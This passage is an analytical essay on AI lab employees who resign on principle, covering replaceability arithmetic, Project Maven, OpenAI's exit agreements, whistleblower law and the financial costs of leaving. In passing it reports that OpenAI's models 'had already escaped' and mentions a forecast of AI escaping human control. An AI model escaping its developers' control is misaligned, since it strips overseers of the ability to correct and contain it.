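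Glover thought it more promising to look at the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down weapons research on principle will probably look for something useful to do instead, which a rival applicant who doesn't choose jobs on principle is less likely to do. The refusal may also make the work a little less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking hypocritical. Someone who takes the job meaning to work slowly has to deceive people every day, and Glover doubted that anyone could keep that habit out of the rest of their life.

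Glover admitted that side effects might not be enough to justify refusing for an obscure scientist with a large family and poor prospects, which is very nearly George's position. A refusal by somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell would have been a different case.

Glover called the side effect he thought people most often underrate a spiral. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. Similarly, one resignation may make the next one easier. But it is hard to know in advance how many resignations it takes to start a spiral, or whether one will start at all.

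Glover also considered whether the excuse might be harmful even where it is correct. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College lecture notes on the essay, explains the worry that if people generally accepted the excuse, they would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour, so those who understood it properly might have to keep it to themselves. The excuse is already familiar at the AI labs. Most of the DeepMind colleagues O'Callahan questioned thought that AI able to replace people was inevitable, and each could cite the others as evidence of this.

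### How much work a departure removes

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, used the argument to help defend taking a lucrative but morally controversial job and giving much of the pay to charity. He didn't extend this to plainly reprehensible jobs, partly because he thought a morally sensitive person probably couldn't do one. A critic writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre replied, citing Hannah Arendt, that ordinary people do terrible jobs all the time. O'Callahan's long hesitation at DeepMind supports the critic, since he is a very morally sensitive engineer.

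80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, later backed away from the replaceability argument. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it admitted that it had sometimes presented the argument too simply and used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs, and it apologised for being slow to correct this. The argument shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. The employer may find nobody suitable at the same salary, or the next-best candidate may be noticeably worse and will leave a gap somewhere else. If a job appears to do a lot of harm, a person who takes it may still do a lot even if their true effect is only half as large.

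It is easy to make this exact. Suppose an engineer contributes v units of work a month and would have stayed for another T months. After the engineer leaves, the post is empty for t months, and then a replacement contributes r units a month. The lab loses all the engineer's work while the post is empty, and after that it loses only the difference between the two people:

work lost = v·t + (v − r)(T − t)

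Suppose an engineer does one unit of work a month (v = 1) and would have stayed for another 24 months. The lab takes four months to fill the post, and the replacement does 90% as much work (r = 0.9). The lab loses 4 units while the post is empty and 0.1 × 20 = 2 units over the remaining 20 months, for a total of 6 out of 24. Leaving therefore removes a quarter of the work the engineer would have done, and the replaceability argument holds for the other three-quarters.

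Other invented numbers give very different answers:

| Case | v | r | t | Work lost over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineer | 1 | 0.9 | 4 | 6 |
| Lab finds nobody good enough | 1 | none | 24 | 24 |
| Star researcher | 4 | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| Zealous replacement after four months | 1 | 1.3 | 4 | −2 |
| Zealous replacement already waiting | 1 | 1.3 | 0 | −7.2 |

George is in the bottom row. His rival is ready to start and will work harder, so George speeds up the weapons research by refusing the job. But if a post would stay empty for four months after someone quits, leaving helps the work more than it hinders it only if the replacement is over 20 per cent more productive than the leaver. The older chemist's argument is therefore much stronger for someone deciding whether to accept a job than for someone deciding whether to quit one.

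The second row may better describe a fast-growing company. Kuhn points out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms hire everyone who is good enough instead of filling a fixed number of posts, so a person who stays away leaves them one employee short. A commenter objected that such a firm will eventually lower its standard if good people become scarce, which seems right, though it may take a while.

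Economists would expect a departure to eliminate part of a job. When a person leaves a line of work, pay rises slightly, which draws some new people in and makes employers hire slightly fewer. In the standard model that Kuhn uses, the share of a job that disappears is e_d / (e_s + e_d), where e_d measures how strongly employers respond to pay and e_s how strongly workers do. If employers respond three times as strongly as workers, three-quarters of a job disappears, and in the reverse case a quarter does. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, commenting under Kuhn's essay, put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8. Outsiders can't say where AI labs fall in that range, because the labs don't publish how long their posts stay empty or how good the runners-up were.

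Six months of one person's work is still very little to a big lab, since a thousand equally productive researchers do that much in about an hour. But treating it as nothing would repeat the bandits' mistake. Suppose the thousand researchers raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point over two years. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to 80 million deaths, or 80,000 per researcher. An engineer whose departure removes six months of work, a quarter of that share, saves 20,000 lives on average.

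I wouldn't put any weight on the figure itself.

The argument that one engineer's departure matters assumes that the engineer is right about the danger and that the danger shrinks in proportion to the work, which it won't if a rival builds the same technology first. But an engineer who accepts both assumptions can't also say that leaving is too small to matter.

### Stars, safety researchers and people hired from rivals

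Alex Turner guessed that Google wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but might care if ten who were hard to replace did. The table partly supports him. The lab loses 640 units when ten stars leave and 600 when a hundred ordinary engineers leave, although each star is worth only four engineers. But a hundred engineers would be harder to replace if they all left at once. If their posts stayed empty for eight months instead of four, the loss would rise to 960.

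Turner was thinking more about bargaining power than lost work. A star engineer can use the threat of leaving only while the company's decision is still open, and Google had already signed the Pentagon contract by the time Jeff Dean left.

The same calculation has the opposite meaning for safety researchers, because they think their work reduces the danger. With an ordinary replacement, the lab loses 6 months of safety research. If the replacement cares less about the problem and does half as much useful work, the loss is 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 14 months.

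However, a safety researcher can usually go on doing safety research somewhere else. Josh Engels, for example, went from DeepMind to METR. If someone in his position is 80 per cent as useful outside the lab, they do 19 months' worth of work there over two years, while the lab loses only 6 months' worth because it hires a replacement, so being replaceable becomes a reason to leave. This calculation assumes that the replacement wasn't already doing equally good safety work, and that outsiders can do the work, which isn't true of research that needs unreleased models.

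The effect of a departure also depends on where the replacement comes from. Suppose the lab fills an ordinary engineer's post by hiring from a competitor. If the competitor takes four months to find someone a tenth less productive than the person it lost, it loses about 5 months' work. Adding the lab's 6 brings the industry's loss to 11. If the competitor never finds anyone, the industry loses the full 24. An engineer who worries about one company's contracts will care about the lab's loss, while one who worries about superintelligence should care about the industry's total.

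A departure can also increase the total amount of AI work. If the engineer moves to another lab that creates a post for them, they do 24 months' work there while their replacement does 18 at the old lab. If the replacement came from outside the industry, the industry gets 42 months of work instead of 24. Coxon avoided this by leaving AI altogether.

### Who is left

Hirschman worried that the members who care most about an organisation's faults are the first to leave. Suppose that 60 of a lab's 100 researchers are seriously concerned about its direction. Each year a fifth of the concerned researchers quit, and only a quarter of their replacements share the concern. After three years, about 37 of the 100 researchers are concerned, even though nobody has changed their mind.

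The leavers could prevent this by persuading the people they leave behind. In the first year 12 concerned people leave and 3 arrive, so the leavers would have to win over 9 colleagues, or three for every four who quit. A farewell email is unlikely to persuade that many, but a resignation that the whole company argues about for a week might.

The evidence is mixed on whether departures leave a company with fewer employees who will raise concerns. Kokotajlo said that nearly half of OpenAI's long-term risk staff had left by 2024, yet 330 of its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* two years later. OpenAI evidently still had, or had newly hired, many people willing to say they were worried. But signing was easy because the company endorsed the letter. It is less clear whether those 330 would object to something management wanted, and the dismissals that autumn won't have encouraged them to.

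### Project Maven and its aftermath

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the best-known case of staff changing an AI company's conduct. In April 2018 employees circulated a letter asking Google to leave the project, and about 4,000 eventually signed it. News broke in mid-May that about a dozen people had resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Six days later Google published the principles that ruled out weapons.

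In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, though it also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

Google backed down less than three weeks after the resignations, but it had also faced the petition and weeks of bad press, and no one can separate their effects. Google had about 85,000 employees, so losing the work of a dozen can't have hurt it. If those departures had an effect, it was probably through what Glover calls a spiral, by making management worry about how many of the other 4,000 signers would follow.

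The Pentagon continued Maven regardless. Other contractors took over, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became one of the most important. Companies can be replaced, just as people can, and anyone who wanted to stop the military from using AI on drone footage failed.

The petition and the dozen resignations had more effect on Google itself, and the effect lasted for years. The company's ban on weapons stayed in place until February 2025, and as late as March 2026 some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because of what its staff had done eight years earlier. But the ban was only a policy, and the managers who adopted it under pressure could drop it once the pressure had gone. Google signed the classified contract fourteen months after dropping the ban.

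The Google employees who objected in 2026 had much less success. About 600 signed the letter against the classified deal, compared with 4,000 in 2018, although the company had roughly doubled in size. They had less time to collect signatures, which explains some of the gap. Some people who would have signed may have left. Others may have been afraid, since Google had dismissed dozens of employees in 2024 after sit-ins over its work for Israel. Some may also have changed their minds about military work after Russia invaded Ukraine. Google was also under more pressure to accept the deal, because the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing.

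Turner, Mayrhofer and Kirsch all left after Google had signed the contract, which was still in force when Liguori resigned over it in October. In 2018, by contrast, Google had a contract coming up for renewal and could let it lapse without breaking it. People who want to change a particular decision probably have to leave, or credibly threaten to, before the company makes it.

### The week Coxon resigned

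Coxon posted his statement late on Tuesday 8 September 2026, and politicians responded unusually fast. Within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. By Friday Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, had quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation, which years of hearings had not done.

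Four days after Coxon's post, his former boss, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

Much of the change that Coxon's resignation seems to have caused in the industry was under way before he wrote anything. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence the week before his post, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. A poll released the day after the post found that 68 per cent of likely voters supported the bill, including 63 per cent of Republicans. Pollsters need time to question 1,300 people, so most respondents had probably never heard of Coxon.

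The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that on Monday 7 September, a day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. That same week, senators demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). They would have had good reason to do so even if Coxon had not resigned.

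Voters were also angry about AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Lichtenberg notes that opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and that by September 77 per cent of people in one survey worried that data centres would push up electricity prices. With elections in November, a politician risked little by sounding alarmed about AI.

Amodei doesn't credit Coxon either. He wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", and the first of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He may well have been working on the essay already, since a three-part plan for regulating an industry is hard to write in four days. But an essay is easy to publish earlier than planned, and Anthropic had a reason to hurry after a former employee told 100 million people that it was gambling with their lives, though only people at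 the company would know whether it did.

The best evidence that Coxon made a difference is a comparison with *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published six weeks before Coxon's warning. Data centres were already unpopular by then, OpenAI's models had already escaped, and some of the letter's signers were far senior to Coxon. Yet Lichtenberg found that none of four earlier warnings, including the letter, drew such a quick response from both parties. Sharma's resignation in February had reached only about a million people. So the circumstances weren't enough by themselves, and something about Coxon's warning helped provoke the response.

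Coxon's effect may have been partly luck, since small accidents can decide which of several similar posts spreads. People who give warnings are also replaceable. If the public was ready to be frightened in September 2026, another insider would probably have frightened it before long. David Robinson published his essay on 3 October, less than four weeks later. If his essay, or the next one, would have had the same effect, then Coxon brought the reaction forward by a month or two, which could still matter a good deal just before an election.

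Coxon may also have encouraged a few others to speak out or leave. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a former DeepMind researcher, said in the days after the post that he had left after seven years and turned down other AI companies because of "severe concerns" about how much power the labs hold. Jason Wolfe, who still worked at OpenAI, called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying". Speaking up seems to have become easier, but it is less clear that leaving did. O'Callahan, Kirsch and Liguori all resigned within seven weeks of Coxon, though O'Callahan and Liguori had both been moving towards it for months.

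None of this had yet slowed AI development. The week before Coxon's post, the Trump administration had persuaded the whole G20 to support light regulation of AI, and President Trump went on talking about beating China. He largely dismissed the warnings as fearmongering, Hallas (2026) reports in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*. Some of Amodei's critics thought his proposal was too weak. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports that lawmakers wanted a ban on superintelligence and laws making companies liable for harm. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should be trusted to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares.

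### Leavers who start rival labs

The departures that changed AI most are probably the ones that created new companies. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google to control advanced AI, and Ilya Sutskever left Google to join them. Dario Amodei, who had led much of the work on OpenAI's early language models, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a lab that took safety more seriously. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 after disputes in which safety played a part, and co-founded Safe Superintelligence within weeks.

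By the arithmetic above, leaving to start a new lab is the worst way to leave for anyone who thinks the race is the problem. The old lab replaces its staff, the new one hires more, and investors who might not have funded one lab's expansion fund two. Anthropic had a chatbot ready in the summer of 2022 but at first held it back to avoid making things worse. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began selling its own chatbot the following March.

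Anthropic's founders defend themselves by saying they have made the AI race safer. Amodei describes the aim as a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds and the others have to compete with it on safety. Some evidence supports this. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind released similar policies within a year. In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which its founders could do only because they had left OpenAI and started their own company. The Pentagon then got what it wanted from OpenAI and Google.

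Amodei also argues that holding back could leave AI to authoritarian governments. This is the replaceability argument applied to a company, and it too depends on how soon someone else would have done the work, and how well. In 2021 that wasn't obvious. Google had invented the design behind modern language models but was slow to build products with it until ChatGPT alarmed its managers. The handful of people who left OpenAI knowing how to train very large models were much harder to replace then than a pretraining researcher is now, so what they did next mattered more than almost any resignation since.

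## What leaving costs

Most people who quit an AI lab on principle lose money, and some also face legal threats, visa problems or months of strain. How much they lose depends largely on what they object to. A researcher who dislikes one employer can move to a rival and may lose nothing, while one who gives up AI altogether can forgo more in a year than most people earn in twenty. Anthropic's founders are an exception, because leaving OpenAI made them extremely rich. Forbes estimates that each of the seven is worth more than $3.7 billion, and all have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*).

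### Pay and the date of leaving

In 2025, OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees shares worth $1.5 million each, on average, on top of salaries that start above $200,000 for many jobs. Google's employees received about a sixth as much in shares, adjusted for inflation, before the company went public in 2004. The typical OpenAI employee probably gets less than $1.5 million, because a few star researchers raise the average. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts Anthropic's staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year. That is the cost to the company, and much of it is probably shares too.

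In April 2025, OpenAI cut the time new employees must wait before owning any of their shares from the usual one year to six months, and it abolished the wait that December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). It wanted new employees to take risks without worrying that they might lose their jobs before then (Nusca, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, 2025). The change also made it cheaper for a new employee to resign on principle.

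Suppose a lab grants an engineer $6 million in shares over four years, which comes to $125,000 a month, and the share price stays the same. The engineer keeps the following:

| Leaves after | No waiting period | Six-month wait | One-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $500,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6 months | $750,000 | $750,000 | Nothing |
| 12 months | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
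| 30 months | $3.75 million | $3.75 million | $3.75 million |

Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before the end of its waiting period, so he kept none of his shares there. Nobody has published the size of his grant, but at an assumed $125,000 a month, he gave up $750,000 that he could have had by working until November, and he had already worked four of the six months required. Someone with the same grant who joined and left OpenAI on the same dates would have kept $500,000.

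Anthropic's shares also rose after Coxon left. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) put the company's value at $965 billion in June, and its November price range valued it at up to $1.4 trillion. If the number of shares stayed about the same, $750,000 of them at the June price would have been worth nearly $1.1 million at the top of that range. Coxon still had his OpenAI shares, though, so he was not left poor.

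Engineers who leave with vested shares may still be unable to sell them to cover living expenses. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the position of Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months to start a company, not for reasons of conscience. He has about $700,000 in OpenAI shares but can't sell them until OpenAI lists and a subsequent lockup period ends. He thought the shares could plausibly lose half their value after the listing. Someone in Ho's position who wanted to criticise OpenAI would be living on savings, and the criticism could lower the value of their shares.

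People who joined earlier have had chances to sell shares through tender offers, which private companies sometimes arrange so that investors can buy from staff. Wilson (2026) reports in *AI liquidity* that OpenAI and Anthropic employees had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. So two engineers with the same wealth on paper can have very different amounts of cash when they consider resigning.

### OpenAI's exit papers

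Daniel Kokotajlo risked shares that had already vested. When he resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, the company's standard exit papers made keeping them conditional on a promise not to criticise it. The letter and release that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff worked as follows:

1. OpenAI paid staff partly in units, its equivalent of shares. The agreements granting these units already required anyone who left to sign a release in order to keep the vested ones.
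2. When an employee resigned, the company sent a letter giving them 60 days to sign.
3. By signing, they gave up most legal claims against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation against whistleblowers. They also promised not to make disparaging statements in a way likely to harm its reputation, with no end date.
4. If they signed and later broke the agreement, OpenAI could take the units back and recover its legal costs.

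Companies often pay departing employees extra to sign such a release, but OpenAI offered its employees only what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested shares "egregious and unusual".

The agreement also required signers to keep its terms secret. They could discuss the terms only with a lawyer, an accountant, a tax adviser and their closest family, and were liable if any of those people talked. They couldn't tell a former colleague who was about to face the same choice. This probably helps explain why the threat to vested shares, which existed from 2019, didn't become public until 2024.

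Kelsey Piper exposed the system in Vox on 17 May 2024 and published many of the documents five days later. She found two cases in which OpenAI gave people only seven days to sign. It refused to give one of these people another week to consult a lawyer. When another former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign, the company stopped threatening to cancel his shares and said instead that it would exclude him from future tender offers, which might have left him unable to sell the shares for years.

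The day after Piper's first article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He wrote that the company had never taken back anybody's shares, that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that he hadn't known about the provision. But Piper then found his signature on the 2023 documents that set up the company holding the shares and gave it wide powers to cancel them. Altman may have signed without reading every clause. Jason Kwon, another senior executive, had signed the letter that stated the condition plainly, so he had less excuse for not knowing about it.

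OpenAI then withdrew most of what people had complained about. It said it would never cancel vested shares, even if the owner had refused to sign. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Piper noted that although OpenAI said it expected former staff to remain able to sell their shares, it hadn't ruled out excluding critics from a sale. Former staff still had to keep the company's secrets.

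### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

Kokotajlo had refused to sign before any of this became public. On the forum LessWrong, simeon_c suggested that donors repay Kokotajlo some of what he had lost. Kokotajlo replied that the shares would probably have made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* values them at about $2 million, so losing them would have left the family with roughly $350,000. He asked people not to worry, because the family was "doing fine".

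When Kokotajlo wrote this, he thought he had lost his shares. OpenAI later promised to let him keep them, so in the end he only risked losing them. The company was worth about $80 billion at the time and $830 billion by February 2026. If he still has the shares, they could now be worth as much as $20 million, though new shares issued since then will have reduced that figure.

In hindsight, the people who signed to protect their shares didn't need to give up their freedom to criticise the company. But OpenAI might never have changed its policy if everybody had signed. All the other former employees benefited from the risk Kokotajlo took by refusing to sign.

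One person in the thread asked whether Kokotajlo would have done more good by signing and giving the money to charity. He said he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it, and he didn't yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI. His doubt was reasonable in April 2024, when he was comparing $2 million with a freedom he might never use. His choice looks much better now because the publicity that followed freed other people to speak too, which $2 million in donations could hardly have achieved.

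### The right to warn

Kokotajlo was also one of the thirteen signers of the June 2024 open letter on whistleblowing, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested shares;
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
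- to let staff discuss risks publicly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had just granted much of the first request. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide whether the other channels had failed and might publish something useful to a rival or a thief. The signers tried to limit this risk by agreeing that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, people should use it first. A company that dislikes leaks therefore has a good reason to set one up.

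All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign openly.

In *The Open Letter*, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, accepts that whistleblowers need protection but complains that the signers concentrated on this rather than on the dangers themselves. He also suggests that if they believed the dangers were so serious, a safer world would be reward enough for speaking. This is a fair challenge to someone who has savings and a specific danger to report. But Kokotajlo had already put most of his family's wealth at risk, and the signers wanted rules that would also work for people who couldn't afford to do that.

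### What the law protects

As the signers pointed out, whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, which excludes most of what people who leave AI work object to. The Microsoft test that Kokotajlo disclosed broke an agreement between two companies, and Sofia Liguori objected to contracts that Google was free to sign.

There are reasons to limit protection to cases involving illegality. A court can decide whether a company broke a rule much more easily than whether it is taking too much risk with superintelligence. Employers also need staff to carry out lawful policies, even if some staff dislike them. But governments usually regulate a new technology years after it appears, so this limit leaves people least protected when the dangers are new.

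U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill in May 2025 to narrow this gap, with support from both parties. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect people who report security weaknesses or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the senator's office, says the bill covers former employees as well as current ones. A worker whose employer retaliated could get their job back and receive double the lost pay.

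Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that twenty-two groups had backed the bill in a letter to the chairman of the committee responsible for it. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no action on the bill between its referral to that committee and June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

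The table compares the bill with the main laws already in force.

| Law | What a worker can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | Government or managers |
| California's 2026 AI law | A specific danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the AI law | Government or managers with power to act |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Fraud against shareholders of a listed company | Federal agencies, Congress or managers |
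| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or neglect of a serious danger from AI | Congress, the Justice Department or managers |
| EU whistleblower directive | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer or regulators, and the public in some cases |
| British whistleblower law | A crime, a breach of a legal duty, or a danger to anyone's health or safety | The employer or regulators, and the press under strict conditions |

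Under California's AI law, a danger counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Zoë Hitzig's fears about advertising in ChatGPT would not qualify. However, the law requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. A lab that breaks its published promises may therefore be breaking the law, and an employee in a safety role is protected when reporting it. Jan Leike had no such protection in 2024, when OpenAI failed to give his team the computing power it had promised.

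The European Union has gone further in making risky conduct illegal. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a researcher who thinks a lab is neglecting this can allege a breach. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the Act since August 2026. But a researcher in San Francisco who used the channel would probably struggle to rely on European protection against an American employer. The Act also exempts AI used only for military purposes, so it does not cover the contracts that most of the recent Google leavers objected to.

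Since 1998, British law has protected reports of danger even if nobody has broken the law, and it overrides any contract that forbids such a report. This matters to DeepMind's staff in London. An employee who went straight to a newspaper would have to meet further conditions, such as acting reasonably and not for personal gain. It is unclear whether a tribunal would protect a report that one of Google's customers might harm people abroad.

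A stock-market listing will give OpenAI and Anthropic staff some protection. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company can't punish employees for reporting that it has defrauded shareholders. If a lab told investors that its safeguards worked when its own tests showed otherwise, a safety researcher who reported this might be covered.

All of these laws are more useful to people who stay than to people who resign. A court can order a company to reinstate someone it dismissed and pay their lost wages, but a person who left voluntarily usually wants neither. They need to know that the company won't sue them or interfere with their shares. OpenAI's 2024 release agreement sent disputes to private arbitration and made the loser pay the winner's lawyers. If each side spent $300,000, a former employee with an 80 per cent chance of winning would still have a 20 per cent chance of owing $600,000.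 Many people would keep quiet rather than take that risk, even if they thought they were in the right. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the Right to Warn signers without charge, but few people who leave can expect that.

### What happens to whistleblowers

Estimates of how often whistleblowers in other fields suffer for speaking up vary widely, depending on whom the researchers studied. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which oversees federal employment, surveyed about 42,000 federal workers in 2010. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and believed they had been identified, about a third said they had suffered reprisals or threats.

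Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) found a much higher rate in a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees they could identify as having exposed a fraud, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost important duties. The difference isn't surprising, because the federal survey included many small complaints that a manager could fix in a week, while a major fraud threatens the careers of the people running the company.

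The effects on health can be severe. In the Netherlands, Peter van der Velden and colleagues (2019) studied 27 whistleblowers and found that about 85 per cent had severe symptoms such as anxiety, depression, distrust or trouble sleeping, a far higher rate than in the general population. But the sample was small, and whistleblowers who are still suffering may be more willing to take part than those who have recovered.

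These figures apply only loosely to engineers who resign from AI labs. Most people in the studies reported wrongdoing while they still worked for the organisation, so it could punish them at work. Someone who has resigned can't be fired, and AI researchers can find new jobs more easily than most accountants who have exposed a fraud. The studies are a better guide to the risks of staying and objecting, as the three safety researchers did before OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026.

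No one has surveyed people who left AI labs, so the evidence on strain comes from their own accounts. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "a bit scared of media attention". Mrinank Sharma hadn't expected his resignation letter to bring invitations from podcasts and news programmes. He wrote that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly before a quiet period, and he then went silent as planned. Leaving may have been partly a relief for Liguori, who had found it a strain to fight Google from inside.

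Suchir Balaji died in November 2024, three months after leaving OpenAI. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute. There is no public evidence that leaving the company or criticising it caused his death.

### New jobs and a larger audience

Many of the best-known leavers found work that suited them better. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop. It published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. About a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours. Ed Newton-Rex started a non-profit that certifies AI companies that train on licensed work. Jack Poulson, who left Google over its Chinese search engine, founded a group that investigates technology companies' ties to governments. Timnit Gebru raised $3.7 million for an independent research institute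 within a year of leaving Google.

Publicity can also make people rich. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, which he disputed. That June he published a long essay predicting that AI would soon surpass people, and a year later he was running an investment fund of more than $1.5 billion. He didn't leave on moral grounds, but his case shows that a former insider with a striking forecast can attract investors as well as reporters.

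These examples probably make leaving look safer than it is, because people who do well afterwards are easier to find. Nobody has traced most of the dozen or so employees who left Google over Project Maven, so it isn't known whether they found better jobs or regretted leaving.

What a person can do next also depends on how much of the industry they object to. Take an engineer who earns $1.7 million a year in salary and shares:

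| Next job | Pay in the first year | Lost compared with staying |
|---|---|---|
| Similar job at a rival lab | $1.7 million | Nothing |
| Safety research at a non-profit | $300,000 | $1.4 million |
| University post | $150,000 | $1.55 million |
| No job for a year | Nothing | $1.7 million |

People with the broadest objections to AI work tend to give up the most pay by acting on them. Leike could join Anthropic, but Coxon could not take the best-paid jobs open to him without contradicting himself. The pay figures after the first are illustrative, but the pattern should hold.

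California bans nearly all contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, which makes changing employers easier. Britain allows such contracts if they are reasonable, and DeepMind has reportedly kept some staff there from working for rivals for up to a year. It pays them during that time, so they mainly lose up to a year of work in a field that changes every few months.

### Who can afford to leave

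An engineer with $2 million in the bank who spends $10,000 a month can live for more than sixteen years without a job. An engineer with $60,000 who spends $12,000 a month supporting two children would run out of money in five months. If both think their lab is doing something wrong, only the first can resign without another job lined up. Hinton was 75 when he left Google, and René Mayrhofer had a tenured university post.

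Having a family can raise the cost of leaving in ways that don't appear in salary figures. Under OpenAI's 2024 exit letter, health insurance ended on the last day of the month in which the employee left, so leaving on 1 June instead of 31 May meant another month of cover. After that, former employees had to pay for the cover themselves to keep it. A healthy 27-year-old might hardly notice the change, but a parent with a sick child would have to plan the resignation around it.

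Many foreign engineers in the United States have an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer. If they resign, they usually have 60 days to find another employer to sponsor them, change to a different visa or leave the country. Those who object to the whole AI industry have to find a sponsor outside it, and those who have to leave the country may have to take their children out of school in the middle of the year.

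Visa concerns could affect a large share of AI researchers. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top-ranked researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Many of those from abroad will since have become permanent residents or citizens, so these figures don't show how many need a visa. But researchers who do need one have a strong reason to stay quiet that most of their American colleagues don't share.

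The public therefore probably hears too little from people with new jobs, young families or temporary visas, and more from those who are young and unattached or have worked long enough to be rich. This could distort what the public learns, because these groups may have different objections. An engineer on a work visa might worry more about surveillance of foreigners, as Mayrhofer did, while a wealthy researcher might find it easier to concentrate on dangers several years away. Nobody has measured whether objections divide along these lines.

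Money from donors could make leaving less dependent on personal wealth. simeon_c wanted a fund to repay part of Kokotajlo's loss so that others would be more willing to refuse such contracts. Another person in the thread thought a lawsuit against OpenAI would help more people, because a ruling against its terms would protect employees who had never heard of the fund. A lawsuit also would not let critics claim that donors had paid someone to resign. Neither the fund nor a lawsuit would do much for an engineer with 60 days left on a visa. A non-profit that could offer a job and file the paperwork in time would help more.

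## How colleagues and the public judge those who leave

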